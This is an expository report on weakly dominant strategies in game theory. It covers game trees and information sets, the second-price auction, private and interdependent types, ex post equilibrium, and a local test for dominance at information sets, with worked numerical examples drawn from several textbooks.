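# Weakly dominant strategies in games with private types and information sets

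## What does it mean for a strategy to be weakly dominant?

A strategy is weakly dominant for a player when it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. A player who has such a strategy can follow it without predicting anyone else's behaviour. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) note in *Multiagent Systems* that dominant strategies are rare in games that arise naturally. They matter most in deliberately designed games, and the standard example is an auction in which the best bid is what the object is worth to the bidder.

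### Players, payoffs, trees and tables

A game has two or more players, each with a set of strategies. Once every player has chosen a strategy, the rules determine an outcome, such as who gets a painting and at what price. Each player ranks the possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number that records this ranking. Bonanno (2024) stresses in *Game Theory* that payoffs show only the order of a player's preferences. If one outcome has a payoff of 10 and another has a payoff of 5, the player prefers the first, but the numbers don't measure by how much.

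The rules alone do not determine what a sensible player will do, because players may rank the same outcomes differently. In Bonanno's example, Sarah and Steven each choose Split or Steal. If both split, they share a prize; if only one steals, that player takes all of it; if both steal, neither gets anything. A greedy Sarah and a fair-minded Sarah would be playing different games under these same rules.

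When players move one after another, game theorists draw the game as a tree. Each point in the tree corresponds to a history, the sequence of moves that led there, and each branch is a possible next move. In a small example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, player 1 first chooses A or B. After A, player 2 chooses C or D and the game ends. After B, player 2 chooses E, which ends the game, or F, after which player 1 chooses G or H and the game ends.

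A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every point at which a player might have to act. Player 1 has two such points and so four strategies: AG, AH, BG and BH. AG and AH are different strategies even though a player who opens with A never chooses between G and H. Player 2 also has four strategies: CE, CF, DE and DF. Listing one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns turns the tree into a table, called the normal form. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

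| | CE | CF | DE | DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 3, 8 | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |
| AH | 3, 8 | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |
| BG | 5, 5 | 2, 10 | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| BH | 5, 5 | 1, 0 | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |

The tree has five endings and the table has sixteen cells, so many of the cells are repeats. The table also leaves out the order of the moves.

In this tree everyone sees every earlier move. Often players do not, and information sets represent what they cannot see. An information set is a set of histories that the player who must move cannot tell apart. The available moves must be the same at every history in the set; otherwise, as Osborne (2005) points out in *Strategic and extensive games*, the player could work out from the options which history had occurred. A strategy picks one move for each information set, since a player cannot plan to act differently in positions that look the same to her. Information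 sets can also represent simultaneous choices. If Sarah moves first in Split or Steal, and Steven's two histories, "she split" and "she stole", are in one information set, the tree describes the original game.

A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she knew or did earlier. This means that any two histories in one of her information sets must contain the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and moves. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example without perfect recall, in which a player chooses L or R and, after L, faces the same choice again without remembering that she has already made it. Playing L and then R would give her a payoff of 100, but both choices lie in one information set, so any strategy without randomisation picks the same move at both and never earns the 100. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, restricts the theory to games with perfect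 recall, and the definitions that follow apply to those games.

### Strict dominance, weak dominance and a dispute over words

Take one player and call a complete specification of everyone else's strategies a contingency. In the table above, each column is a contingency for player 1 and each row is one for player 2. If the game includes chance moves, such as the deal of a card, a contingency also fixes how they turn out. Write u(a, c) for what the player gets from strategy a in contingency c. Then, for two of her strategies a and b:

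- a strictly dominates b if u(a, c) > u(b, c) in every contingency c;
- a weakly dominates b if u(a, c) ≥ u(b, c) in every contingency c, and u(a, c) > u(b, c) in at least one;
- a and b are payoff-equivalent if u(a, c) = u(b, c) in every contingency c.

The two Sarahs show the difference between the first two. These are Sarah's payoffs only, with Bonanno's numbers:

| | Steven splits | Steven steals |
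|---|---|---|
| Greedy Sarah splits | 3 | 2 |
| Greedy Sarah steals | 4 | 2 |
| Fair-minded Sarah splits | 4 | 2 |
| Fair-minded Sarah steals | 3 | 1 |

For the greedy Sarah, Steal weakly dominates Split because Steal is better if Steven splits, and if he steals, she gets nothing either way. For the fair-minded Sarah, Split strictly dominates Steal.

All three relations compare two strategies, whereas calling a strategy dominant compares it with all the others. A strategy a is weakly dominant if u(a, c) ≥ u(b, c) for every alternative b and every contingency c. It is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates every alternative. A strictly dominant strategy is also weakly dominant under this definition, though Bonanno by convention reserves "weakly dominant" for strategies that are not strictly dominant.

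In the tree game, BG weakly dominates BH, because G gives player 1 more than H when player 2 plays F and the two plans do equally well otherwise. Yet neither player has a weakly dominant strategy. Player 1 does better with B against CE (5 rather than 3) and with A against CF (3 rather than 2). Player 2 does better with F against BG and with E against BH.

Textbooks define "weakly dominant" differently. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call a strategy weakly dominant only if it weakly dominates every alternative, so it must be never worse than any of them and strictly better than each against at least one profile of the other players' strategies. They call a strategy that is merely never worse "very weakly" dominant, and rate this the least important of their three notions of dominance because two payoff-equivalent strategies very weakly dominate each other. Bonanno and Li both call a strategy "weakly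 dominant" if it is never worse, while Etessami, in *Strategic Games*, calls such a strategy simply "dominant". The article *Very weakly dominant strategies* (2024) uses "very weak dominance" for a different concept, which is weaker than ordinary weak dominance and stronger than Nash equilibrium.

From here on, this report follows Bonanno and Li in calling a strategy weakly dominant if it is never worse than any other. However, we still say "a weakly dominates b" only if a is also better than b in at least one case. Game trees are a good reason for this choice. Suppose we raised player 1's payoffs after A until opening with A was best whatever anyone else did. AG and AH would still be payoff-equivalent, since they differ only in a move that is never reached after A. Under Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition, neither would then be weakly dominant, so player 1 would have no weakly dominant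 strategy even though A was clearly her best opening move.

Li compares expected payoffs, averaging over the chance moves. This test is easier to pass than one that requires a strategy to do at least as well as every alternative for each outcome of the chance moves. Suppose a player may accept or refuse a fair coin toss that pays her 3 on heads and −1 on tails. Accepting yields 1 on average and refusing yields 0, so accepting is weakly dominant in Li's sense. If we treat heads and tails as separate contingencies, accepting is no longer weakly dominant, because refusing is better on tails.

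### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner pay the second-highest bid instead of her own. Under that rule, it is weakly dominant for a bidder to bid exactly what the object is worth to her.

Let v be the object's value to one bidder, which the others usually don't know, and let p be the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays p, so her payoff is v − p. If she loses, her payoff is 0. Her own bid only determines which of these two payoffs she gets, so for any given p, no bid can earn her more than the larger of v − p and 0.

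Bidding v always earns her the larger of v − p and 0, where p is the highest rival bid. If p is below v, she wins and gets v − p, which is positive. If p is above v, she loses and gets 0, which is better than the negative v − p she would get by winning. If p equals v, she gets 0 however the auctioneer breaks the tie. These cases cover any number of rivals, because the highest of their bids is the only one that affects her payoff.

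Numbers make it plain where a wrong bid hurts. Say the object is worth 10 to her, and compare bids of 8, 10 and 12:

| Highest rival bid p | Bid 8 | Bid 10 | Bid 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 8 | 10 − p | 10 − p | 10 − p |
| between 8 and 10 | 0 | 10 − p | 10 − p |
| between 10 and 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 − p (a loss) |
| above 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bids of 10 and 12 give different results only when p is between them. At p = 11, a bid of 12 wins an object worth 10 for a price of 11, a loss of 1, while a bid of 10 loses the auction and costs nothing. The loss approaches 2 as p nears 12. A bid of 8 does worse than a bid of 10 when p is between 8 and 10. At p = 9, bidding 8 means losing an object she could have bought for 9, which forgoes a gain of 1. The forgone gain approaches 2 as p nears 8. For every other p the three bids do equally well, apart from exact ties, which never make 8 or 12 better than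 10. So 10 weakly dominates both other bids and strictly dominates neither.

In a passage that Li quotes, Vickrey writes that each bidder can consider only what the article is worth to him, which brings "a considerable saving in mental strain".

The proof assumes that a losing bidder does not care what the winner pays, and Bonanno notes that the theorem fails without this assumption. For example, suppose the highest rival bid is 20 and our bidder is spiteful, so that when she loses she wants the winner to pay as much as possible. She then prefers bidding 19 to bidding 10, because a bid of 19 makes the winner pay 19.

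### Best replies, to every belief or to one

Players who have no dominant strategy must think about what the others are likely to do. A belief is a probability distribution over contingencies: it gives each contingency c a probability q(c), and the probabilities add up to 1. The expected payoff of strategy a under that belief is the sum over all contingencies of q(c) × u(a, c). A best reply to the belief is a strategy whose expected payoff is at least as high as that of any alternative. (Averaging puts more weight on payoffs than ranking does. The numbers must now be such that their expected value represents the player's preferences over gambles.)

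A strategy is weakly dominant exactly when it is a best reply to every belief. Suppose first that a is weakly dominant, and take any alternative b and any belief q. In each contingency c, u(a, c) ≥ u(b, c). Multiplying both sides by q(c), which is never negative, and summing over c preserves the inequality, so a has at least the expected payoff of b. Now suppose that a is a best reply to every belief. Then a is a best reply when the player is certain of a single contingency c, so u(a, c) ≥ u(b, c) for every b. Since this holds for every c, a is weakly dominant.

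The same averaging applies when players randomise. Etessami uses it to show that if one strategy does at least as well as another against every profile of rivals who do not randomise, it also does so against rivals who do. Börgers (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, observes that a single decision-maker never strictly gains from randomising their own choice, because the expected payoff is an average of the individual options' payoffs and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

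Suppose the bidder in our auction thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be 9 or 11. A bid of 10 wins only against 9, earning 1 half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A bid of 12 wins in both cases, earning 1 or losing 1, for an expected payoff of 0. A bid of 8 never wins, so its expected payoff is also 0. If instead she is sure that the highest rival bid is 5, all three bids earn 5 and all three are best replies. So a weakly dominated strategy may still be a best reply to some beliefs, namely those that rule out the contingencies where it does worse. By contrast, if a strictly dominates b, then a has the higher expected payoff under any belief, and b is never a best reply. Osborne illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does. He writes that we can predict the confession with "no reference to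 her belief" about the other suspect.

In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder with value 10 wants to bid just over 4 if she is sure the highest rival bid is 4, and just over 7 if she is sure it is 7. No single bid is a best reply to both beliefs, so she has no weakly dominant strategy and has to form a view of how her rivals will bid.

Nash equilibrium is the usual tool for games like that one. It is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Osborne interprets it as a steady state in which people who play the game many times against changing opponents learn what the others do and find no reason to change. If every player has a weakly dominant strategy, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to whatever the others do.

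An equilibrium strategy need not be weakly dominant, as one of Osborne's examples shows. Two players each choose B or C. They get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing C is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. A player who thinks the other will choose C with probability q expects 2q from C and 1 − q from B, so C is her best reply only if q is at least one third. Her equilibrium strategy is therefore best for her as long as her expectations about the other player are roughly right.

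Even the second-price auction has equilibria of this fragile kind. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and Ann bids 0 while Bob bids 20. Bob wins and pays nothing. Ann could win only by bidding at least 20 and paying 20, for a net loss of 10, so neither bidder can gain by changing only their own bid. But 0 is a good bid for Ann only because she expects Bob to bid 20. If he bid 5 instead, she would miss a gain of 5, whereas a bid of 10 would be a best response in both cases.

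Bonanno gives a more extreme example. Two players each write down a number no smaller than 1. Whoever writes the lower number x receives x − 1, and the other receives nothing. If they tie, both receive nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to write 1, since at any other pair of numbers at least one player can gain by switching. But writing 1 always earns 0, while any higher number never earns less than 0 and sometimes earns more, so every other strategy weakly dominates writing 1. Writing 1 is a best reply only to an opponent who also writes 1.

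## What changes when the other players' types are private?

In Split or Steal, Sarah knows whether she is greedy or fair-minded, but Steven may not. Game theorists call a player's private information her type. Sarah has two possible types, and in an auction a bidder's type is usually what the object is worth to her. Private types make little difference to a player who has a weakly dominant strategy, as long as the others' types do not directly affect her payoff. If they do, she often has no weakly dominant strategy.

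In the 1960s John Harsanyi found a way to turn a game with private types into an ordinary game, and Izmalkov (2005), in *Bayesian-Nash games*, sets out the construction. Before anyone acts, a chance move draws every player's type from a probability distribution, called the prior, that all the players know. Each player then sees only her own type, so at her first move all the histories in which she has the same type lie in one information set. From the prior and her own type she can work out how likely each combination of the others' types is. If types are independent, she learns nothing about the others' types from her own, but if they are correlated, a bidder with a high value may conclude that her rivals probably have high values too.

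A type-strategy is a rule that assigns a strategy to each type of a player. "Bid what the object is worth to you" is a type-strategy, and a bid of 10 is the strategy it assigns to the type with value 10. A player who knows her type has to choose only a strategy, but her rivals don't know her type, so they need a type-strategy to predict what she will do.

Types can differ in beliefs as well as in preferences, so two types of a player with identical payoffs can act differently. In an example from *Game Theory: Analysis of Strategic Thinking* (Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, 2025), Colin chooses between c and d without knowing which of two types Rowena is. Given how Rowena plays, d gives him a payoff of 1 against her first type and 0 against her second, and c does the reverse. One type of Colin assigns probability 3/4 to Rowena's first type and chooses d, for an expected payoff of 3/4 instead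 of 1/4. Another type of Colin, with the same payoffs, assigns her first type probability 1/3 and chooses c, for 2/3 instead of 1/3.

### One type at a time

Whether a strategy is weakly dominant depends on the type of the player who uses it. Strategy a is weakly dominant for type t if u(a, c; t) ≥ u(b, c; t) for every alternative b and every contingency c, where u(a, c; t) is type t's payoff from strategy a in contingency c. The other players' types do not appear in this definition because a contingency already specifies everything those players do.

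One type may have a weakly dominant strategy while another type of the same player has none. Battigalli (2026), in *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which Rowena chooses Top or Bottom and Colin chooses Left or Right. These are Rowena's payoffs:

| | Colin plays Left | Colin plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| First type, Top | 4 | 2 |
| First type, Bottom | 3 | 1 |
| Second type, Top | 2 | 0 |
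| Second type, Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Top is strictly dominant for the first type. The second type prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, so her best choice depends on what she expects Colin to do.

A mechanism is a game designed to select outcomes, such as an auction or a voting procedure. It is strategy-proof if every type of every player has a weakly dominant strategy. The second-price auction is strategy-proof when each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. The type-strategy "bid your value" gives every type a weakly dominant bid, because the proof for a bidder with value v works for any v.

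Many games with private types are not strategy-proof, but privacy is not the reason. Battigalli describes firms that know the market demand and their own costs, but not each other's costs. Suppose there are two firms and the market price is 4 minus their total output. A firm with no costs does best to produce 2 units if its rival produces none, and 1 unit if its rival produces 2. No quantity is best in both cases, whether or not the firm knows its rival's cost.

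### Why the prior drops out

A player who doesn't know the others' types may compare her strategies by their expected payoffs, averaged over those types. Call a strategy "dominant on average" if its expected payoff is at least as high as that of every alternative, whichever type-strategies the others use. Although the averages depend on the prior, this test agrees with weak dominance under two conditions. First, values are private, meaning that a player's payoff from an outcome depends on her own type and not on the others' types. Second, all types of each opponent have the same actions to choose from.

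Let s be a list of the others' types, and let p(s|t) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to it. Let f be the others' type-strategies, so that f(s) is what they do when their types are s. For a player of type t, the expected payoff of a strategy a is the sum over all s of p(s|t) × u(a, f(s); t).

The prior and the others' type-strategies together determine a belief about what the others will do. A weakly dominant strategy is a best reply to every belief, so if a is weakly dominant, it maximizes expected payoff under any prior, whatever type-strategies the others use.

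Now suppose only that a is dominant on average under one particular prior, and pick any contingency c. The other players' type-strategies include constant ones, which assign the same strategy to every type, so let f(s) = c for every s. The expected payoff of a is then the sum over s of p(s|t) × u(a, c; t). Since u(a, c; t) is the same in every term and the probabilities add up to 1, the sum equals u(a, c; t). The same holds for b, so the inequality between the two averages becomes u(a, c; t) ≥ u(b, c; t). Since c could be any contingency, a is weakly dominant.

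In an auction, "bid 9 whatever the object is worth to you" is a constant type-strategy. Few rivals would follow it, but a weakly dominant strategy must be a best response even to unlikely behaviour.

The second half of the proof needs both conditions. Without private values, the payoff could differ from term to term and could not be factored out of the sum. Without equal actions, the constant type-strategies might not exist. Suppose a poor rival can only play L and a rich one can only play R. Strategy a gives our player 3 against L and −1 against R, while b always gives 0. The rival has a single type-strategy, so our player faces a fixed gamble. If the rival is poor with probability 1/2, a has an expected payoff of 1 and is dominant on average. If the probability is 1/5, a has an expected payoff of −0.2 and b is dominant on average. Auctions in which bidders have different budgets come close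 to this case, since a poor bidder cannot make a rich bidder's highest bids.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, equilibrium bids depend on the prior. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito consider n bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, each bids (n − 1)/n of her value, which is half her value when n is 2. To check the two-bidder case, suppose the rival bids half her value. A bid of b, up to 1/2, wins if the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value v then has an expected payoff of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. If high values are more likely, so that the rival's value is below x with probability x², the same calculation gives an equilibrium bid of two thirds of one's value. A first-price bidder with the wrong prior will therefore bid the wrong amount, unlike a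 second-price bidder, who doesn't need the prior to choose her bid.

Extra information about rivals also affects first-price and second-price auctions differently. With two bidders and values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the winner pays half her own value in a first-price auction and her rival's value in a second-price auction, and the seller earns 1/3 on average either way. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) describe a result by Hanming Fang and Morris for the case where each bidder also gets a noisy signal of the rival's value. The two auctions then no longer earn the same on average, and neither reliably earns more. A first-price bidder can use the signal to decide how far below her value to bid, while a second-price bidder still bids her value.

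Bergemann and Morris trace their interest in such questions to Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theorists assumed too much common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. His example was "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences". Neither a player with a weakly dominant strategy nor an analyst predicting her choice needs that assessment.

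### Averaging over chance but not over players

Li's version of weak dominance averages over chance moves, as in the coin toss, but not over the other players' strategies. Suppose the players' type-strategies form an equilibrium. Li points out that, because of this asymmetry, if chance moves with the same distribution of behaviour replace everyone except player 1, she has a weakly dominant strategy, even if she had none before.

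The first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values shows how this happens. Let our bidder's value be 0.8, so that her equilibrium bid is 0.4. The table gives her payoff from three bids:

| Rival | Bid 0.3 | Bid 0.4 | Bid 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who bids 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A person who bids 0.35 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A person who bids 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A device that draws a bid between 0 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

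Each of the three bids does best in one of the first three rows, so a bid of 0.4 is not weakly dominant against a person. The device in the last row draws a number uniformly between 0 and 0.5, which has the same distribution as the bid of a rival who has a uniform value and bids half of it. When the device replaces the rival, our bidder is the only player, so we only need to compare the expected payoffs of the bids. A bid of 0.4 has the highest expected payoff of all possible bids, so it is weakly dominant against the device.

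The odds are the same in both versions, but they are part of the rules when the opponent is the device and a prediction about bidding when the opponent is a person. A player with a weakly dominant strategy in Li's sense doesn't have to predict what other people will do, but she may still need to know the probabilities of the chance moves. This is also why it was harmless to average over a rival's types in the last proof. Chance draws the types, but the rival chooses how her bid depends on her type, and she can make the draw irrelevant by choosing a constant type-strategy.

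### Ex ante, interim and ex post

A player could compare her options at three stages: ex ante, before she learns her own type; interim, when she knows only her own type; and ex post, when she knows everyone's. At the ex ante stage, she compares type-strategies. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito treat this stage as a metaphor, which it often is, since few people choose a bidding rule before they know their own tastes.

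The ex ante payoff of a type-strategy is the average of each type's payoff, weighted by the type's probability. Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 to a bidder, who plans to bid 10 if it is worth 10 and 12 if it is worth 20. If her rival bids 15, she misses a gain of 5 when the object is worth 20, so her ex ante payoff is 2.5 lower than if she had planned to bid her value. She could raise her bid for that type without changing the other. Similarly, if any type with positive probability has a better strategy in some contingency, switching to it for that type alone raises the ex ante payoff in that contingency. With private values and equal actions, a type-strategy is therefore weakly dominant ex ante if and only if it gives every type with positive probability a weakly dominant strategy.

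The ex ante definition does not restrict what a player does at types that have probability zero. If a bidder's value is drawn from a continuous distribution on 0 to 1, each single value has probability zero, so she could plan an absurd bid for a value of exactly 0.5 without lowering her ex ante payoff. The interim definition rules this out because it applies to each type separately.

The tests can also disagree when we compare just two type-strategies. Suppose that switching from one to the other raises one type's payoff by 5 and lowers another's by 1 in every contingency, and that the two types are equally likely. The switch then raises the ex ante expected payoff by 2 in every contingency, so the new type-strategy strictly dominates the old one ex ante. But the second type would still refuse to switch at the interim stage.

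A player with private values and a weakly dominant strategy has no reason to change her strategy after learning the other players' types. Their types affect her payoff only through their actions, and her strategy is a best response to any actions they could take.

### Interdependent values

Values are interdependent when a player's payoff depends on the others' types as well as her own. For example, in Battigalli's envelope game, two players each receive an envelope with a whole number of euros, say from 1 to 3, and see only their own. Each can pay a small fee to offer an exchange, which happens only if both offer. A player with 3 euros should keep them whatever the other does, since an exchange cannot bring her more than 3 and an offer costs the fee. A player with 2 euros has no weakly dominant strategy, because if the other player offers, she gains by offering too when the other envelope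 holds 3 and loses when it holds 1.

The other player takes the same action in both cases and differs only in type. With interdependent values, therefore, a contingency has to include the others' types as well as their strategies. Izmalkov's definition accordingly requires a dominant strategy to be best for every combination of the others' types and everything they might do.

Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction each have a private signal about the object. If a bidder's own signal is ti and her rival's is tj, the object is worth ti + 0.5tj to her. If both bid 1.5 times their own signals, a bidder who wins pays 1.5tj, so her payoff is ti − tj. This is positive exactly when her signal, and hence her bid, is the higher one. She therefore wins whenever winning is profitable and never wins at a loss. The factor 1.5 comes from the case of a tie, because when both signals equal t, the object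 is worth t + 0.5t.

With a signal of 10, she bids 15:

| Rival's signal | Rival's bid | Object's worth to her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | She wins and gains 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 14 | She wins and gains 2 |
| 12 | 18 | 16 | She loses the auction; winning would have cost her 2 |

Type-strategies form an ex post equilibrium if, for every list of types, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others' type-strategies prescribe for their types. In an auction, for example, a bidder in such an equilibrium would not want to change her bid even after learning her rival's signal, provided that the rival follows the equilibrium.

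If the rival departs from it, our bidder may regret her bid. Suppose the rival has a signal of 0 but bids 12 instead of 0. The object is now worth 10 to our bidder, and her bid of 15 wins it for 12, a loss of 2. Any bid below 12 would have avoided the loss. But if a rival with a signal of 10 bids 12, the object is worth 15 to our bidder, and she can gain 3 by winning. She needs a bid below 12 in the first case and above 12 in the second, so she has no weakly dominant bid.

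She would still have no weakly dominant bid if payoffs were averaged over the rival's signals. Suppose the signals 0 and 10 are equally likely. If the rival bids 12 with signal 0 and 100 with signal 10, a bid of 15 has an expected payoff of −1 and a bid of 11 has a payoff of 0. If the rival instead bids 100 with signal 0 and 12 with signal 10, a bid of 15 has an expected payoff of 1.5 and a bid of 11 again has a payoff of 0. No bid is a best reply to both type-strategies.

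Every equilibrium in weakly dominant strategies is an ex post equilibrium, and every ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium. Weakly dominant and ex post equilibria do not depend on the prior. As Izmalkov explains, players in a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium need only be best-replying on average, given the prior and the others' type-strategies. The equilibrium of the first-price auction is Bayesian-Nash but not ex post. Our bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, but if she learned that her rival's value was 0.2, and hence that the rival's bid was 0.1, she would wish she had bid just over 0.1.

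Economists have designed several generalisations of the second-price auction for interdependent values. Chung and Ely (2001), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, observe that these auctions generally do not give bidders dominant strategies. They also show that the auctions have many equilibria, and that in many of these the object does not go to the bidder who values it most.

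### Truthful reports with private values

Even with private values, an ex post equilibrium can consist of strategies that are not weakly dominant. In the earlier second-price auction, Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20, so Bob wins and pays nothing. Suppose they bid this way whatever the object is worth to them, and neither values it above 20. Neither would gain by changing their bid after learning the other's value, so this is an ex post equilibrium. But bidding 0 is weakly dominant for Ann only if her value is 0.

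In direct mechanisms with private values, truthful reporting is weakly dominant whenever it is an ex post equilibrium. In a direct mechanism, each player reports a type and the rules turn the reports into an outcome. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) calls such a mechanism strategy-proof if a truthful report is always a best response, whatever the others do. Truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium if each player's truthful report is best when the others report truthfully, for every list of types. Take any list of reports r that the others might send, true or false. If their types really were r, then r would be the truthful list, so our player's truthful report would be a best reply to it. With private values, her payoff depends only on the reports and her own type, so her truthful report is a best reply to r whatever the others' types are. Since r could be any list, truthful reporting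 is weakly dominant.

Bergemann and Morris's *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (2009) states this equivalence for the strict versions of the two conditions. Their *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) states that if values are private, a designer who can carry out a rule for choosing outcomes in an ex post equilibrium of some mechanism can also carry it out in dominant strategies. In Ann and Bob's case, a designer who wants Bob to have the object for free can collect reports and ignore them. Truthful reporting is then weakly dominant for both because their reports don't affect the outcome.

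The argument breaks down with interdependent values because it matters whether the others' reports are true. In Bergemann and Morris's 2009 example, a planner asks people to report their types, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and then decides how much of a public good to provide. Each person's benefit per unit is her own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types, where γ measures how far values depend on other people's information. The planner sets payments so that truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium. A person's best report is then her own type plus γ times the total amount by which the others have under-reported.

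If the others report their types truthfully, a player should do the same, whatever γ is. If they understate their types, her best report is her own type plus γ times the understatement. Suppose two players have true types 0.4 and 0.6, and the second reports 0.2. With γ at 0.5, the first player's best report is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. With γ at 0, her best report is 0.4 whatever the second player reports. Truthful reporting is therefore weakly dominant only when γ is 0.

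Even ex post equilibrium, the weaker guarantee, is not always available. Bergemann and Morris cite a 2006 result by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues for settings where a person's private information has several dimensions, such as separate signals about different aspects of an object. In these settings, the conditions for ex post equilibrium fail for all but special combinations of preferences. Some of these special cases are economically natural, including the one where people have the same interests and differ only in what they know.

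## How is dominance checked when a player can deviate later in the game?

Weak dominance already accounts for a player who follows a plan for a while and then abandons it. "Follow strategy a until the rival enters, then do something else" is itself a strategy, and a weakly dominant strategy does at least as well as that one too. Li compares whole strategies from the start of the game, so two trees with the same normal form have the same weakly dominant strategies. The game tree can be used to split this large comparison into smaller ones, each at an information set the player can reach.

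### Where two strategies part

To compare two strategies a and b of the same player, we look for the places where they first lead her to act differently. Li calls an information set an earliest point of departure of a and b if it meets three conditions:

1. a and b choose different actions there.
2. In some contingency, play gets there when she follows a.
3. In some contingency, play gets there when she follows b.

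In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's tree, player 1 opens with A or B, player 2 answers A with C or D and B with E or F, and after F player 1 chooses G or H. The only earliest point of departure between BG and BH is the information set after F. AG and BH choose differently both at the opening and after F, but their only earliest point of departure is the opening, because a player who follows AG never reaches the set after F. AG and AH have no earliest point of departure, so they are payoff-equivalent. Two strategies can also have several earliest points of departure. Player 2's strategies CE and DF differ after A and after B, though any single play reaches only one of these sets.

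Although the three conditions don't mention time, with perfect recall they identify the information sets where two strategies first differ. Only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to a given information set, so two strategies that both reach it must prescribe the same moves on the way there. This argument assumes that she does not randomise. Two randomised strategies can differ at her first move and still both reach a later set, so for them Li adds the condition that no earlier set meets the other three.

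Under perfect recall, all her strategies that reach an information set also face the same contingencies there. Say that a contingency reaches the set if at least one of her strategies leads play there against it. She must make the same moves to get to the set in every such contingency, so a strategy that gets there in one of them gets there in all of them.

A forgetful player has no such common list. Suppose she chooses L or R, and a rival chooses l or r without seeing her move. The game continues only after L and l or after R and r. By then she has forgotten her move, so both histories lie in one information set. Her strategies that open with L reach this set only against l, and those that open with R reach it only against r, so no contingency leads both kinds there.

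### The test at each set the strategy reaches

A strategy b departs from a strategy a at an information set if that set is an earliest point of departure of a and b. Zhang (2026) proves in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that a is weakly dominant if and only if, at every information set that a reaches, a does at least as well as every strategy that departs from it there, in every contingency that reaches the set.

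If a is weakly dominant, it passes, because the test only asks for some of the comparisons that weak dominance requires.

Now suppose that a passes the test, and let b be any alternative and c any contingency. Compare the play when the player uses a against c with the play when she uses b against c. Since c fixes everyone else's moves and the chance moves, the two plays follow the same path as long as a and b prescribe the same moves. If they never diverge, they end in the same outcome, so a and b give the same payoff. If they do diverge, it happens at a history where the player moves and a and b prescribe different moves. Both strategies reach the information set containing that history, so b departs from a there, and c reaches the set too. By the test, a gives at least as high a payoff as b against c. Since b and c were arbitrary, a is weakly dominant.

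The test can save a lot of work. The table compares BG and BH in four contingencies, but only CF and DF reach the information set after F. In both, G gives a payoff of 2 and H gives 1.

The test also ignores choices at information sets that a itself rules out. Suppose again that we raise player 1's payoffs after A until A is always her best opening, so that AG and AH are both weakly dominant. AH includes the bad choice H, but a player who follows AH never has to make it. Weak dominance therefore doesn't ensure that a strategy is a good guide after a player's own mistake. If she opened with B by accident, following AH from there would mean choosing H.

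With Li's averaging over chance moves, we instead compare expected payoffs at each information set, conditional on play reaching it, for all strategies of the other players that make this possible. Passing this test at every set still implies weak dominance, because the overall difference in expected payoff between a and b is the sum of the differences at the information sets where they first diverge, each weighted by the probability of reaching that set.

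The converse, that a weakly dominant strategy a does at least as well as any other strategy b at every information set a reaches, now takes an extra step. Strategy b might do better than a at one set but so much worse at another that a still has the higher overall average. We therefore compare a with a hybrid that follows b from the set in question onwards and a everywhere else. The hybrid's payoff can differ from a's only when play reaches that set, so if b did better there, the hybrid would have a higher overall average than a, and a would not be weakly dominant.

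### An empty threat

An entrant decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm already serves. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 and the entrant gets 0. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which costs each firm 1, or accommodates, which earns each firm 1. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Fight if entry | Accommodate if entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
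| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The incumbent has a single information set, reached only if the entrant enters. There, accommodating gives the incumbent a payoff of 1 and fighting gives −1, so accommodating is strictly better. From the start of the game, accommodating is only weakly dominant, because both plans give 2 if the entrant stays out.

This loss of strictness is general. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) proves that if a plan is weakly dominated within a subgame that starts one move later, every strategy that follows the plan there is weakly dominated in the whole game. If the same player makes the opening move, the result covers only strategies whose opening move leads to the subgame. The proof replaces the dominated plan with the better one and leaves the rest of the strategy unchanged. The replacement makes no difference when opponents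 steer play elsewhere, so a plan that is strictly better within the subgame may be only weakly better overall.

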